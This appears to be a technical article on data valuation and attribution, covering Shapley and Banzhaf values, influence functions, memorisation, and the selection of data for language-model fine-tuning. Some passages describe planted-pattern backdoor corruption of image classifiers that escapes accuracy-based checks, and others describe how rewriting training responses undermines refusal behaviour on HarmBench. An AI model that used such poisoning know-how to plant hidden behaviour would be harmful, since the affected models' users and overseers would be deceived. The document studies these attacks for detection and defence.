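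| Weight on the clownfish | Terrier by blue water | Goldfish in a bowl | Blurry clownfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.24 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| 0.33 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | −0.075 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| 0.80 | −0.39 | +0.10 | +0.14 |

Each of the three training photographs ranks first under some weighting. None of these rankings is wrong, but if most of the company's customers upload pictures of fish, the ranking in the bottom row is probably the most useful.

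Alimpertis, Markopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Prediction Framework for Signal Maps*, set such weights deliberately. They predicted mobile phone coverage from measurements collected by people's phones, which cover highways much more densely than the residential streets nearby. They reweighted the prediction error by location before calculating Data Shapley values, because a phone company may care most about places with many residents or a weak signal. When they removed the measurements with low values, which made up 65% to 70% of the data, the share of places without coverage that they found rose from 64% to more than 90%.

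When the owner has not chosen particular weights, the validation set usually serves as a sample of the inputs the model will receive. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) explains that the influence on one arbitrary example varies a lot, so researchers average over a reference set to estimate the effect on the whole distribution. That estimate has a sampling error. If the three photographs in the effect table were a random sample, the terrier's average of +0.10 would have a standard error of about 0.35, which would make it very weak evidence that the terrier helps. With the same spread of effects, a validation set of 1,000 photographs would reduce the standard error to about 0.02.

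A representative sample gives little weight to rare cases. *A Case for Data Valuation Transparency via DValCards* (Naggita and LaChance, 2025) valued the training data for a model that predicts whether a climate simulation will crash. In the dataset, 91.3% of the simulations had succeeded. The failures had lower Shapley values than the successes, so removing low-valued examples made the classes even less balanced. The paper measured value by accuracy, and if the validation set had the same mix, successes counted in total about ten times as much as failures. A version of the Shapley value designed to separate contributions within and between classes gave the two groups similar values.

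### Accuracy against F1

Often the task doesn't determine which measure is right. Accuracy and F1 are both reasonable for a classifier of dogs and fish, and an owner might expect the same photographs to be valuable under both. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two measures give similar rankings on eight datasets, using 100 training examples and 50 test examples from each. They trained logistic regressions and calculated values under both measures with the same random orders of the data, so that differences in the rankings would come from the measure.

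The table shows the Kendall rank correlation between the two sets of values. This correlation is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders.

| Dataset | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.38 | 0.75 |
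| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |

On the credit data, almost three quarters of the pairs reversed order when the measure changed from accuracy to F1. Someone who paid contributors by Shapley value would pay mostly different people under the two measures, although both are measures of how well the same models classify the same people.

The two rankings can differ only because models trained on different subsets make different numbers of positive predictions. If every model made the same number, accuracy and F1 would both rise linearly with the number of correct positive predictions, and the rankings would be identical. Tamine and colleagues set the cutoff for a positive prediction according to the share of positive labels in the training set. A training example's label may therefore have affected its value through the cutoff as well as through what the model learned.

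Banzhaf values were more stable than Shapley values on seven of the eight datasets. On the Titanic data, an example's effects on correct positive predictions and on all positive predictions agreed best in medium-sized subsets, which also dominate the Banzhaf value.

This advantage didn't extend to log loss, which also takes the model's confidence into account. The correlations between Banzhaf values for accuracy and those for log loss (with its sign reversed, so that higher is better) ranged from −0.53 to 0.38. Even on the breast cancer data, where accuracy and F1 agreed almost perfectly, the correlation was 0.18 for Banzhaf values and −0.59 for Shapley values. Accuracy and log loss are both averages over validation examples, so the identity holds for each of them, but it doesn't guarantee that the two measures will give similar values.

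Shapley values also depend on the learning algorithm. On four datasets, Tamine and colleagues replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network and kept accuracy as the measure. The Spearman rank correlations between the two sets of Shapley values ranged from 0.62 to 0.82, though part of the difference probably came from random variation in training the network.

### Arbitrary and gameable values

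Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, argue more broadly that valuing data requires choices that nothing in the task settles, and that a dishonest valuer can use those choices to favour particular contributors.

One such choice is how to treat very small subsets. In Diehl and Wilson's example, a company fits a linear regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records. The regression has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records, yet the Shapley value gives a tenth of its weight to subsets that small. The valuer could use another kind of regression for those subsets or treat them as worth nothing. One software package for data valuation ignores subsets of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the dataset.

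The valuer also has to choose the scale of the measure. Mean squared error and its square root always rank models in the same order, but they can give different Shapley values. Taking the square root shrinks improvements made while the error is still large, so it reduces the credit examples get for being added to small subsets. For classifiers, the valuer has to decide how heavily to penalize a false alarm relative to the reward for a correct detection.

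Diehl and Wilson varied one choice at a time and scaled the payments so that the average contributor received 1 unit. On a credit dataset, they changed only the cutoff size below which they treated a subset as untrained, up to 10% of the data. The Shapley payment differed between the best and worst cutoffs by about 5 units for the median person, and by as much as 15 for some people.

The effect on data cleaning was smaller. Across all the datasets and choices tested, between 2% and 5% of the examples moved into or out of the lowest tenth, which is large compared with the tenth that a filter would remove.

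Banzhaf rankings hardly changed with the treatment of small subsets, which have little weight in the Banzhaf value, but they were about as unstable as Shapley rankings under the other two choices. Leave-one-out effects avoid the problem of small subsets. Their ranking also stays the same if the valuer changes the scale of the measure, because every omission is compared with the same full training set. The effects still depend on the choice of measure and the validation set.

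A dishonest valuer can exploit these choices with little extra computation. Most of the computation goes into training models on many subsets, and the valuer can reuse those models to try different measures. A semivalue adds up separate contributions from each subset size, so the valuer can even find the most favourable treatment for each size independently.

The averaging identity makes manipulation even easier. A photograph's value is a weighted average of the entries in its column, so giving more weight to the rows with its highest entries raises its value. The supplier of the terrier photograph would therefore benefit from a validation set full of dogs near water. Nobody would have to falsify a number, and every value would still satisfy the Shapley axioms.

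Routine preparation of the data can also change the rankings. Naggita and LaChance removed some entries from nine complete datasets and tried 12 ways of handling the gaps. On a survey about contraception, the Shapley values after deleting the incomplete columns had a Kendall correlation of 0.32 with those after filling in estimated values. Their statistical test shows that the two rankings are related, but it doesn't measure how much random sampling alone would make them differ. Some of the difference may therefore be noise in the estimates.

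### Testing a ranking before using it

An owner can best answer these criticisms by checking whether a ranking holds when the measure changes. Tamine and colleagues propose a way to do this without training more models. They plot each training example as a point, using its values under two basic measures as coordinates. Any weighted combination of those measures corresponds to a direction in the plot, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. They then calculate how far the direction can turn, on average, before a chosen number of pairs swap places. The result is a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most stable.

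The effect table allows a simple version of this test. As the weight on the clownfish rises from zero, the terrier and the goldfish swap places in the ranking at 0.33, the terrier and the blurry clownfish at 0.41, and the goldfish and the blurry clownfish at 0.67. If the owner thinks clownfish-like pictures deserve a weight between 0.45 and 0.60, the ranking is the same across that whole range. If the plausible range is 0.20 to 0.50, the ranking depends on the exact weight, because the first two swaps fall within it.

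On the credit data, the score for 500 swaps, about a tenth of all pairs, was 0.08 for Shapley values and 0.82 for Banzhaf values. Some regression datasets were much more stable. When Tamine and colleagues combined squared and absolute error in different proportions, all three semivalues they tried scored 0.99 on the diabetes data and on house prices in Ames, Iowa, and between 0.71 and 0.75 on California house prices.

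A high score applies only to combinations of the measures included in the plot. For example, Tamine and colleagues' analysis of binary classifiers leaves out log loss, the measure under which the Banzhaf rankings changed most. Diehl and Wilson point to a broader check by Tang and colleagues, who repeated their valuation with other kinds of model and other test sets. This check takes more computation, which is probably why few people do it.

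To decide which licences to renew, the owner could calculate each photograph's value under every measure the company would accept. Photographs that rank high under all of them are safe to renew. If the rankings conflict as badly as they did on the credit data, the company has to decide what the classifier should do well before it can decide whom to pay. Suppliers would have good reason to ask for that decision in writing before anyone calculates the values.

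## What goes wrong when whole-model values are used to explain one prediction?

Suppose the company's training set includes one photograph of a leafy sea dragon, a fish that looks like drifting seaweed. A customer uploads a picture of another sea dragon, the classifier correctly labels it "fish", and the owner wants to know which training photograph made that possible. The company has already calculated whole-model values to decide on its licences, so the owner looks among the photographs with the highest values.

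Training on the sea dragon raises the probability of the right label by 0.9 for a picture like the customer's. It also lowers that probability by 0.01 for each of the other 99 pictures in the validation set. Its average effect is

(0.9 − 99 × 0.01) / 100 = −0.0009

so a valuation by average probability marks the photograph as slightly harmful. The owner would not find it near the top of the ranking, and might even delete it as bad data. The classifier would then probably get the next sea dragon wrong.

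The average's negative sign is right for 99 of the 100 pictures. For the other picture, where the training photograph matters most, the sign is wrong and the average is a thousand times too small. Even the sign depends on how many sea dragons happen to be in the validation set.

| Sea dragons among 100 validation pictures | Average effect of the training photograph |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0100 |
| 1 | −0.0009 |
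| 2 | +0.0082 |

The top row is the most likely in practice, because the prediction being explained usually comes from a new input that has no row in the effect table.

A whole-model ranking also gives the same explanation for every prediction. The owner would name the same five photographs to explain a sea dragon, a spaniel and a goldfish. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10. A whole-model ranking would have produced only five different training images across all the lists. Ordinary influence functions produced 4,869, and a method designed to find examples specific to each prediction produced about 26,430.

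### Removing the support for one prediction

Ilyas and colleagues measured how few training images a single prediction can depend on. For each of 300 random CIFAR-10 test images, they looked for the smallest group of training images whose removal would make newly trained networks misclassify that test image on average.

Ilyas and colleagues could not try every group of training images, so they used the datamodel for each test image. Because a datamodel is linear, the k images whose removal lowers the predicted margin most are those with the largest positive weights. They removed the top 10, then the top 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280, and trained 20 networks after each removal. They used the average margins to estimate how many images they had to remove before the margin reached zero. To be safe, they then removed a fifth more than the estimate, and in 92% of cases the new networks got the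 test image wrong on average.

For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training images was enough to make the prediction wrong, according to the paper's introduction. Its detailed results put the figure at 250 or fewer. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 was enough. The best of the other methods tested, which included influence functions and TracIn, needed to remove more than 600 images to reach the same fifth. Mislabeling the chosen images had a much stronger effect than removing them, and 35 wrong labels per test image were enough to make half of the predictions wrong.

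Removing 200 training images probably has little effect on overall accuracy. When Ilyas and colleagues removed a random quarter of the training data, or 12,500 images, accuracy fell only from 93.00% to 91.77%. Images chosen for their effect on one prediction may affect overall accuracy more than random ones do, but each would have to matter more than 60 times as much for 200 of them to cause the same fall.

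Each test image has its own group of training images, but a whole-model ranking can supply only one group for all test images. Each training image in a group of 200 may also have only a small effect on the prediction, and an even smaller average effect across all test images.

In text classification, the group can be as small as one example. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, used influence functions to search for such groups in logistic regressions. One of their models wrongly classified a favourable film review as negative, and removing a single negative review from the training data would have reversed that decision. Both reviews mentioned sex and drugs but had little else in common.

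Their success varied widely between datasets. With word counts as input, they reversed 78% of the predictions on film reviews but only 11% of those on student essays. They also point out that removing any one of several separate groups of training examples may reverse the same prediction, so the group they find is not necessarily the only explanation.

Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use these groups to contest automatic decisions. A student given a poor grade by an essay-marking system could argue that the few training essays responsible for the grade had wrong labels or weren't relevant. Whole-model values would help little with such an appeal. The negative film review, for example, was presumably labelled correctly and may well help the classifier with most other reviews.

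Tailor and colleagues ran a newer version of the removal test, removing only training examples with the same label as the test input. On CIFAR-10, TRAK was almost as good as their own method at finding groups whose removal caused a mistake, although it had failed to find the planted images in their other experiment. A method can evidently be good at finding a group that a prediction depends on without being good at finding the source of a planted error, so a good result on one test is only weak evidence of a good result on the other.

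### Memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, had already found single training images that strongly affect a network's predictions on one or two test images and hardly affect the rest. They were testing Feldman's theory of why neural networks memorise. According to the theory, photo collections contain many rare kinds of picture, some with only one training example, and a network can recognise another picture of that kind only if it has memorised the example. The network can't distinguish a useful rare example from a mislabelled one, so it memorises both.

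They defined a training image's *memorisation score* as the probability that a network labels it correctly after training on it, minus the same probability after training without it. A score near 1 means that the network labels the image correctly only if it was trained on it. They measured each training image's effect on each test image in the same way. They estimated all these numbers together by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the training data and using the difference-of-averages estimator.

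Feldman and Zhang then looked for strong pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class. In a strong pair, the training image has a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raises the probability of the right label on the test image by at least 0.15. The table shows their results for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs).

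| Dataset | Strong pairs | Test images in those pairs | Test images with only one strong training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33% of the test set) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

To check the effects, they removed every CIFAR-100 training image in a strong pair, at most 2% of the training set, and trained 100 new networks. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Those images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so accuracy on the other 9,112 fell by only about 0.2 points.

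These training images are clearly valuable to the whole model as a group, but the value of each one is almost too small to detect. A training image that raises the probability of the right label by 0.15 on one of 10,000 test images, and does nothing else, has a whole-model value of 0.000015. The standard deviation of overall accuracy between training runs was 0.28 percentage points, nearly 200 times that value.

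Some of the strongest pairs result from how people collected the data. When the effect was above 0.4, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. But more than 80% of the effects were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were separate pictures that looked very similar.

Feldman and Zhang also tried training the network once and then retraining only its last layer on each subset, which was 720 times faster. With this method, only 38 training images in CIFAR-100 had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorising happens in the earlier layers. Ghorbani and Zou's data valuation experiments on images also retrained only the last layer, and values calculated that way could miss the effect of a memorised photograph even before any averaging.

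Later work found similar benefits in text. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) removed the most memorised 30% of the training examples from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and accuracy fell by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 points when a random 30% was removed. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. If so, their effects may extend beyond the lookalikes that Feldman and Zhang found.

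Other researchers have revised the idea that memorising improves accuracy. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty that discourages memorisation during training. The penalty raised the test accuracy of one kind of network on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but lowered the accuracy of another kind on CIFAR-100. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* shows that memorising does particular harm when a model relies on a misleading shortcut for most of its data and memorises the exceptions. For linear models, *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?* (Cheng and Barber, 2026) proves that whether memorising helps depends on how much noise the data contain.

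These results concern whether a model should memorise. They don't contradict the removal experiment, in which nearly all the lost accuracy came from a small part of the test set.

### Corruption aimed at one output

Hammoudeh and Lowd note in their survey that people sometimes corrupt training data to change particular predictions. If the corruption changes predictions only on unusual inputs, it can do what the attacker wants without lowering overall accuracy.

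Tailor and colleagues planted patterned images in CIFAR-10. The trained networks made the planted mistake on nearly every test image with the pattern, but their accuracy on ordinary test images did not change. A validation set of ordinary pictures therefore would not measure the harm done by the planted images. Even if one of 10,000 validation pictures carried the pattern, getting it wrong would lower accuracy by only 0.0001, and that drop would be divided among the planted images.

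Researchers still use data valuation to look for corrupted data. *LAVA* (2023) describes detecting planted patterns and other targeted corruption as conventional tests for valuation methods. A method passes the planted-pattern test if the model makes the planted mistake less often after researchers remove the examples the method marks as bad.

A valuation can pass this test if the corrupted examples also disturb some ordinary predictions. But if a corrupted example doesn't affect ordinary predictions, no matter what else is in the training set, its value will be close to zero. A normal value is therefore weak evidence that an example is harmless. An owner who has noticed a suspicious output should measure how the training data affects that output, preferably for whole groups of examples.

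### When the average is a good guide

Some training examples harm nearly every prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd illustrate this with a linear regression on points close to the line y = 2x, plus one outlier at x = 5 and y = 1.2, where the line would give 10. The outlier tilts the fitted line so much that the model predicts all of the training points poorly. The outlier is a large part of the explanation for any of these bad predictions, and a whole-model value would also rank it lowest.

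Many mislabelled examples have a similar, if weaker, effect. Suppose a mislabelled photograph lowers the probability of the right label by 0.05 on 95 validation photographs and raises it by 0.01 on the other 5. Its average effect is −0.047. For a new prediction of the same kind, this average has a 95% chance of having the right sign, and when it does, it is close to the right size. This is probably why low values were useful for finding wrong labels in Ghorbani and Zou's experiments.

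But a large network can memorise a wrong label and make few other mistakes because of it, in which case the average is again close to zero. Feldman and Zhang found mislabelled images among those with the highest memorisation scores.

Barshan and colleagues object to explaining a prediction with training examples that affect the whole model. They observe that the examples with the largest influence scores are often outliers or mislabeled, and that the same few appear in the lists for many different inputs. Such lists may help a developer debug the model, but they are unsatisfying for a user who wants to know about one prediction. Their method, RelatIF, therefore divides each influence score by a measure of the example's effect on the whole model. In a test on handwritten digits, removing the top example chosen by RelatIF changed the losses on the training set about a tenth as much as removing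 the one chosen by ordinary influence functions.

If a widely harmful example really did cause the mistake, this correction moves it down the list by dividing by its overall effect, even though deleting it might be the best repair. The owner of the photograph classifier can avoid this by starting with the uncorrected scores for the clownfish and then checking the average effect of each photograph near the harmful end. If a photograph's average is also strongly negative, the photograph may be mislabelled or otherwise faulty, and removing it should help in general. The terrier by blue water scores −0.60 for the clownfish but averages +0.10, so the owner would do better to keep it and buy more pictures of fish in blue water.

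## What goes wrong when scores for single predictions are used to value data?

A company that has scored its training photographs to explain a few mistakes may want to use the same scores to decide which licences to renew. Averaging the scores over a representative validation set gives each photograph's value for average loss. But people often take shortcuts by scoring the photographs on a handful of inputs, adding up raw effects on loss when they care about accuracy, or using each photograph's effect on the model's loss on that same photograph, which requires no test inputs.

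### Scoring on too few inputs

Suppose customers complain about 40 of the classifier's last 1,000 predictions, and the company scores its photographs only on those 40. A photograph's score is the amount by which it lowers the loss. One photograph raises the loss by 0.30 on each of the 40 and lowers it by 0.05 on each of the other 960. Its average score is −0.30 on the complaints, but (960 × 0.05 − 40 × 0.30)/1,000 = +0.036 on all the predictions. Customers complain only about mistakes, so the scores leave out the predictions that the photograph helps to get right, and collecting more complaints would not remove this bias.

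Scores can also depend on how the test inputs are worded. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) studied how to choose data for *instruction tuning*, which trains a language model on requests paired with good responses. One method they tested was LESS, which compares the gradients of training and validation examples much as TracIn does, but uses only the gradients' directions and allows for the Adam optimiser. They worded the same validation examples in five ways, keeping the content unchanged, and selected the top 5% of the training data for each version.

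They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of examples in both, divided by the number in either. For Llama-2-7B, the overlap averaged 48% over five tests. For Qwen3-4B, a newer model, it was only 13% on school maths problems, so two selections shared fewer than a quarter of their examples. Gu and colleagues raised the average for Llama-2-7B to 58% by using gradients from a single layer that is less sensitive to wording, and by also considering how similar the texts are in meaning.

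Two different selections can still produce similarly good models. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared LESS with a version that needs less computation because it uses gradients from only the network's last layer. The two versions ranked individual examples differently, but the resulting models' test scores differed by only 1.3 points on average. A company could therefore train on either selection, but if it paid suppliers according to their examples' scores, a change of method or wording could change who was paid.

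Even stable scores may be too narrow. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) found that LESS did well on the test it was aimed at but averaged 39.94 across all tests, compared with 41.31 for the paper's own method.

### Adding up raw effects on loss

Suppose training photograph A lowers the loss on one validation picture by 5.0 and has no other effect, while training photograph B lowers the loss on each of 100 validation pictures by 0.04. Summing the reductions gives 5.0 for A and 4.0 for B, so A ranks higher, although it can correct at most one answer.

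A may not correct even the one prediction whose loss it lowers. A classifier with two labels gets a picture right when the loss is below about 0.69. If A lowers the loss from 5.7 to 0.7, the probability of the right label rises from 0.3% to 49.7%, and the answer is still wrong. B would correct all 100 answers if their losses fell from 0.71 to 0.67, but none if they fell from 0.10 to 0.06, because those answers were already right. Summing the loss reductions ranks A above B, which is correct for an owner who measures average loss but can be wrong for one who measures accuracy.

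Gradient methods tend to give most weight to inputs the model gets badly wrong. In the last layer, the gradient is the error in the predicted probabilities multiplied by the network's internal representation of the input. With two labels and equally large representations, an input has a gradient 99 times as large when the model gives its correct label a probability of 1% as when it gives it 99%. A mislabelled validation image can also have a very large gradient, and adding up raw scores then gives high values to training images that push the model towards the wrong label.

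Comparing only the directions of gradients doesn't fully solve the problem. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied LESS to seven tests at once and found far larger influence scores for some tests than for others. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had the highest average influence score, so LESS chose many examples for their effect on it. But after training on the 10% of the data that LESS chose, the model scored 64.7 on MMLU, compared with 64.9 after training on a random 10%.

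Dai and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores for each validation input by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 2.5 for the picture that A helps and 0.02 for each picture that B helps. The subtraction changes every photograph's total by the same amount, so we can leave it out. After the division, A's total is 2 and B's is 200. Rescaling can also magnify noise, because the scores for a validation input that no training example affects much will have a very small standard deviation.

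The table shows average results on the seven tests for Llama-3-8B.

| Rule for choosing training data | 5% of the data | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 |
| Largest sum of scores | 44.2 | 44.6 | 44.9 |
| Highest score on any one validation input | 44.2 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| The same, after rescaling | 44.3 | 45.6 | 45.7 |

The sum did better than random selection at 5% but worse at 10% and 15%. Rescaling helped, although at 15% it only matched random selection. These differences are less than one point, so they are weak evidence about which rule is best.

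Text length can also distort scores. A language model's gradient for a text is usually an average over its tokens, and this average tends to shrink as texts get longer. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes how influence scores therefore favour short, less informative texts unless researchers correct for this.

### Using an example's effect on itself

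*Self-influence* is a training example's effect on its own loss. With influence functions, it is (1/n) · g_i · H⁻¹ · g_i, the usual formula with the training example in place of the test input. It can't be negative at a minimum of the training loss. It measures how strongly an example affects the model, but not whether that effect improves other predictions.

In the taxi model, the past rides of 1 km for €4 and 2 km for €3 have gradients of −2 and 2. Both therefore have a self-influence of ¼ · 2 · (1/2.5) · 2 = 0.40. But their scores for the new ride that costs €3 are +0.20 and −0.20, respectively.

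People sometimes treat high self-influence as a sign that an example is informative. Vo, Nguyen and Gupta (2026), in *TAKE*, prove that, under certain conditions, this favours noisy examples if the scores come from the end of training:

1. Suppose every clean example has a gradient no longer than ε, because the model fits it well, and every noisy one has a gradient of at least δ.
2. A clean example's self-influence is then at most ε² divided by the Hessian's smallest curvature.
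3. A noisy example's is at least δ² divided by its largest curvature.
4. Noisy examples therefore score higher whenever δ/ε is greater than the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures.

The steps omit the factor 1/n, which is the same for every example. If the ratio of curvatures is a million, the last condition requires the noisy gradients to be more than a thousand times as long, though Vo and colleagues call it mild. The proof also wouldn't apply to a network that has memorised its wrong labels so well that their gradients are small.

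The opposite approach is to treat high self-influence as a sign of a bad example. This can work because a model often has to change a lot to fit a wrong label that the other data contradict. But *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, points out that rare, useful examples also have high self-influence. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score is self-influence measured by correctness. They found that about 32% of ImageNet's training images scored at least 0.3. Removing those images lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. To tell useful examples from bad ones, the owner has to measure their effects on other inputs.

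Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, found that naturally occurring errors behave differently from the artificial ones researchers usually test. They shuffled the answers to 10% of the training questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. When they ranked the training questions by self-influence, 94% of these artificial errors were in the top 30%. Of 205 questions that experts had checked, none of those with wrong answers were in the top 20%. One possible reason is that people make the same mistake on similar questions, so the wrong answers support one another. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) similarly warns that self-influence may fail to reveal memorisation when near-duplicates are present.

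Removing examples with high self-influence helped most when the data were very poor. Bejan and colleagues trained a translation model on sentence pairs collected from the web, more than 90% of which they considered noise. Keeping only the tenth with the lowest self-influence raised BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 21.36 to 30.45. But removing the 10% with the highest self-influence from TriviaQA, a carefully written set of quiz questions, lowered the F1 score from 80.17 to 76.96.

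### The same methods on three tasks

Jiao and colleagues built a benchmark that makes it possible to compare how well attribution methods work for different purposes. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, give every method the same training data, a small reference set and a trained language model. The method scores each training example for its effect on the reference set, and the benchmark uses the scores to select examples. It then tests the selection on one of three tasks:

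- *Training data selection.* The benchmark trains a model on the selected examples and measures its performance.
- *Toxicity and bias filtering.* The method has to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among about 10,000 harmless ones. A harder version adds safe refusals of harmful requests, which look similar to the unsafe examples.
- *Factual attribution.* The method has to find the training examples that taught the model a given fact. Jiao and colleagues changed names in these examples, for instance from Microsoft to Google, so that matching words would not be enough to find them.

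They also included simpler methods that don't estimate the effect of training, such as the BM25 keyword search. Rep-Sim compares the model's internal representations of two texts. RDS+ is a version of Rep-Sim that considers every token. WildGuard is a language model trained to recognise unsafe text.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, except for WildGuard, which does not depend on the model. The first column is the average accuracy on three tests after fine-tuning on 5% of the available data. The filtering scores would be 1 if every unsafe example ranked above every safe one. The last column is the share of the relevant examples found in the top 50.

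| Method | Data selection | Filtering | Filtering with safe refusals | Factual attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.8 | – | – | – |
| BM25 | 60.7 | – | – | 0.313 |
| Rep-Sim | 62.1 | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| RDS+ | 63.0 | – | – | – |
| WildGuard | – | 0.827 | 0.817 | – |
| Gradient similarity | 60.6 | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 61.2 | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 |

No method leads in every column. Gradient similarity narrowly came first in factual attribution, but fine-tuning on the data it selected gave worse results than fine-tuning on random data. So a method can be good at finding the examples behind a fact and still be bad at choosing training data. The three random selections averaged between 61.7 and 61.9, so variation among random selections probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

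LESS and gradient similarity also often misidentified safe refusals as unsafe examples. A company that pays by score could therefore penalise the suppliers whose data make the model safer.

Selection for pretraining gave slightly better results. Jiao and colleagues took a model with about a billion parameters at two points in its training, selected 10% of a pool of a million web texts, and trained the model on them for another 200 steps. At the later point, the average score on seven tests was 49.83 with random texts, 50.26 with texts chosen by gradient similarity, and 50.63 with texts chosen by a classifier that rates how educational a text is. Gradient similarity took about 11 times as much computation as random selection, and the classifier took 1.07 times as much. The scores for gradient similarity and the classifier were each the best from several settings for how much randomness to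 add to the selection. Random selection had no such setting, so the comparison may slightly favor the other methods.

### Past influence and future usefulness

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that the examples with the most influence on a model so far are not necessarily the best ones to train on next. Data that helped a model gain an ability may add little afterwards, while other data may become useful only after the model has learned its prerequisites. The paper defines the value of a change to the data as its effect on a chosen measure, given the model's current state, the rest of the training mix and the amount of training left. A score for past influence doesn't take these conditions into account.

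Their position paper reports no new experiments. Its main example is a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues, who used influence functions to find the sources of toxic language in a small model. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model's predictions of ordinary text 21% worse on a standard measure.

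Scores for whole documents had mixed toxic passages with common words and odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then scored individual tokens, subtracted their influence on non-toxic text, and penalised about 2% of the tokens during training. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, and the model remained about as fluent. Matlin and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown that this works on other text collections, or that it beats a classifier that needs little computation, once the computation for finding the tokens is included.

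They want developers to look for a general property that explains why certain data help, then use that property to select new data. They say their position would fail if selecting data this way did no better than less compute-intensive methods given the same total computation.

Influential examples may also be poor choices for extra training weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, fine-tuned four language models and used influence functions to find the examples that most affected whether the models admitted that a question had no reliable answer. They took 2.5% of the training data from each end of the ranking and either doubled the weight of those examples or deleted them. Neither change worked reliably better than the same change to random examples, and some effects were the opposite of what the influence functions predicted.

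Luo and colleagues also rewrote the responses in these examples while keeping the questions. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses were refusals and less often when they were answers. Rewriting random examples had much smaller effects.

They found a similar pattern when they tested whether OLMo2-7B refused harmful requests. The table shows its scores on HarmBench, where higher means safer. With the training data unchanged, it scored 0.841.

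| Change to the selected examples | Most helpful by influence | Most harmful by influence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite responses to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite responses to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the supposedly helpful examples made the model slightly less safe, and doubling the weight of the supposedly harmful ones made it slightly safer. But rewriting the supposedly helpful examples to comply with requests did far more damage than rewriting random ones. The scores therefore identified examples that could strongly affect the behaviour, but not whether more training on them would help. So a company that buys more data like its highest-scoring examples may not get the improvement it expects.

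### Paying per output or per model

A company can divide the revenue from each output according to the scores for that output, or divide its total revenue according to each supplier's contribution to the whole model. Suppose two suppliers provide all the training data, and three customers each buy one output for €1. The scores are Shapley values for the fall in loss.

| Output | Supplier A's score | Supplier B's score | A's share of €1 | B's share of €1 |
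|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | €0.90 | €0.10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | €0.10 | €0.90 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | €0.10 | €0.90 |
| *Total* | *9.2* | *2.8* | *€1.10* | *€1.90* |

If the company divides the whole €3 by the total scores instead, A gets 3 × 9.2/12 = €2.30 and B gets €0.70. The training data improved the first output ten times as much as either of the others, but each customer paid the same price. The two methods would agree if the prices were proportional to the improvements, at €2.50, €0.25 and €0.25.

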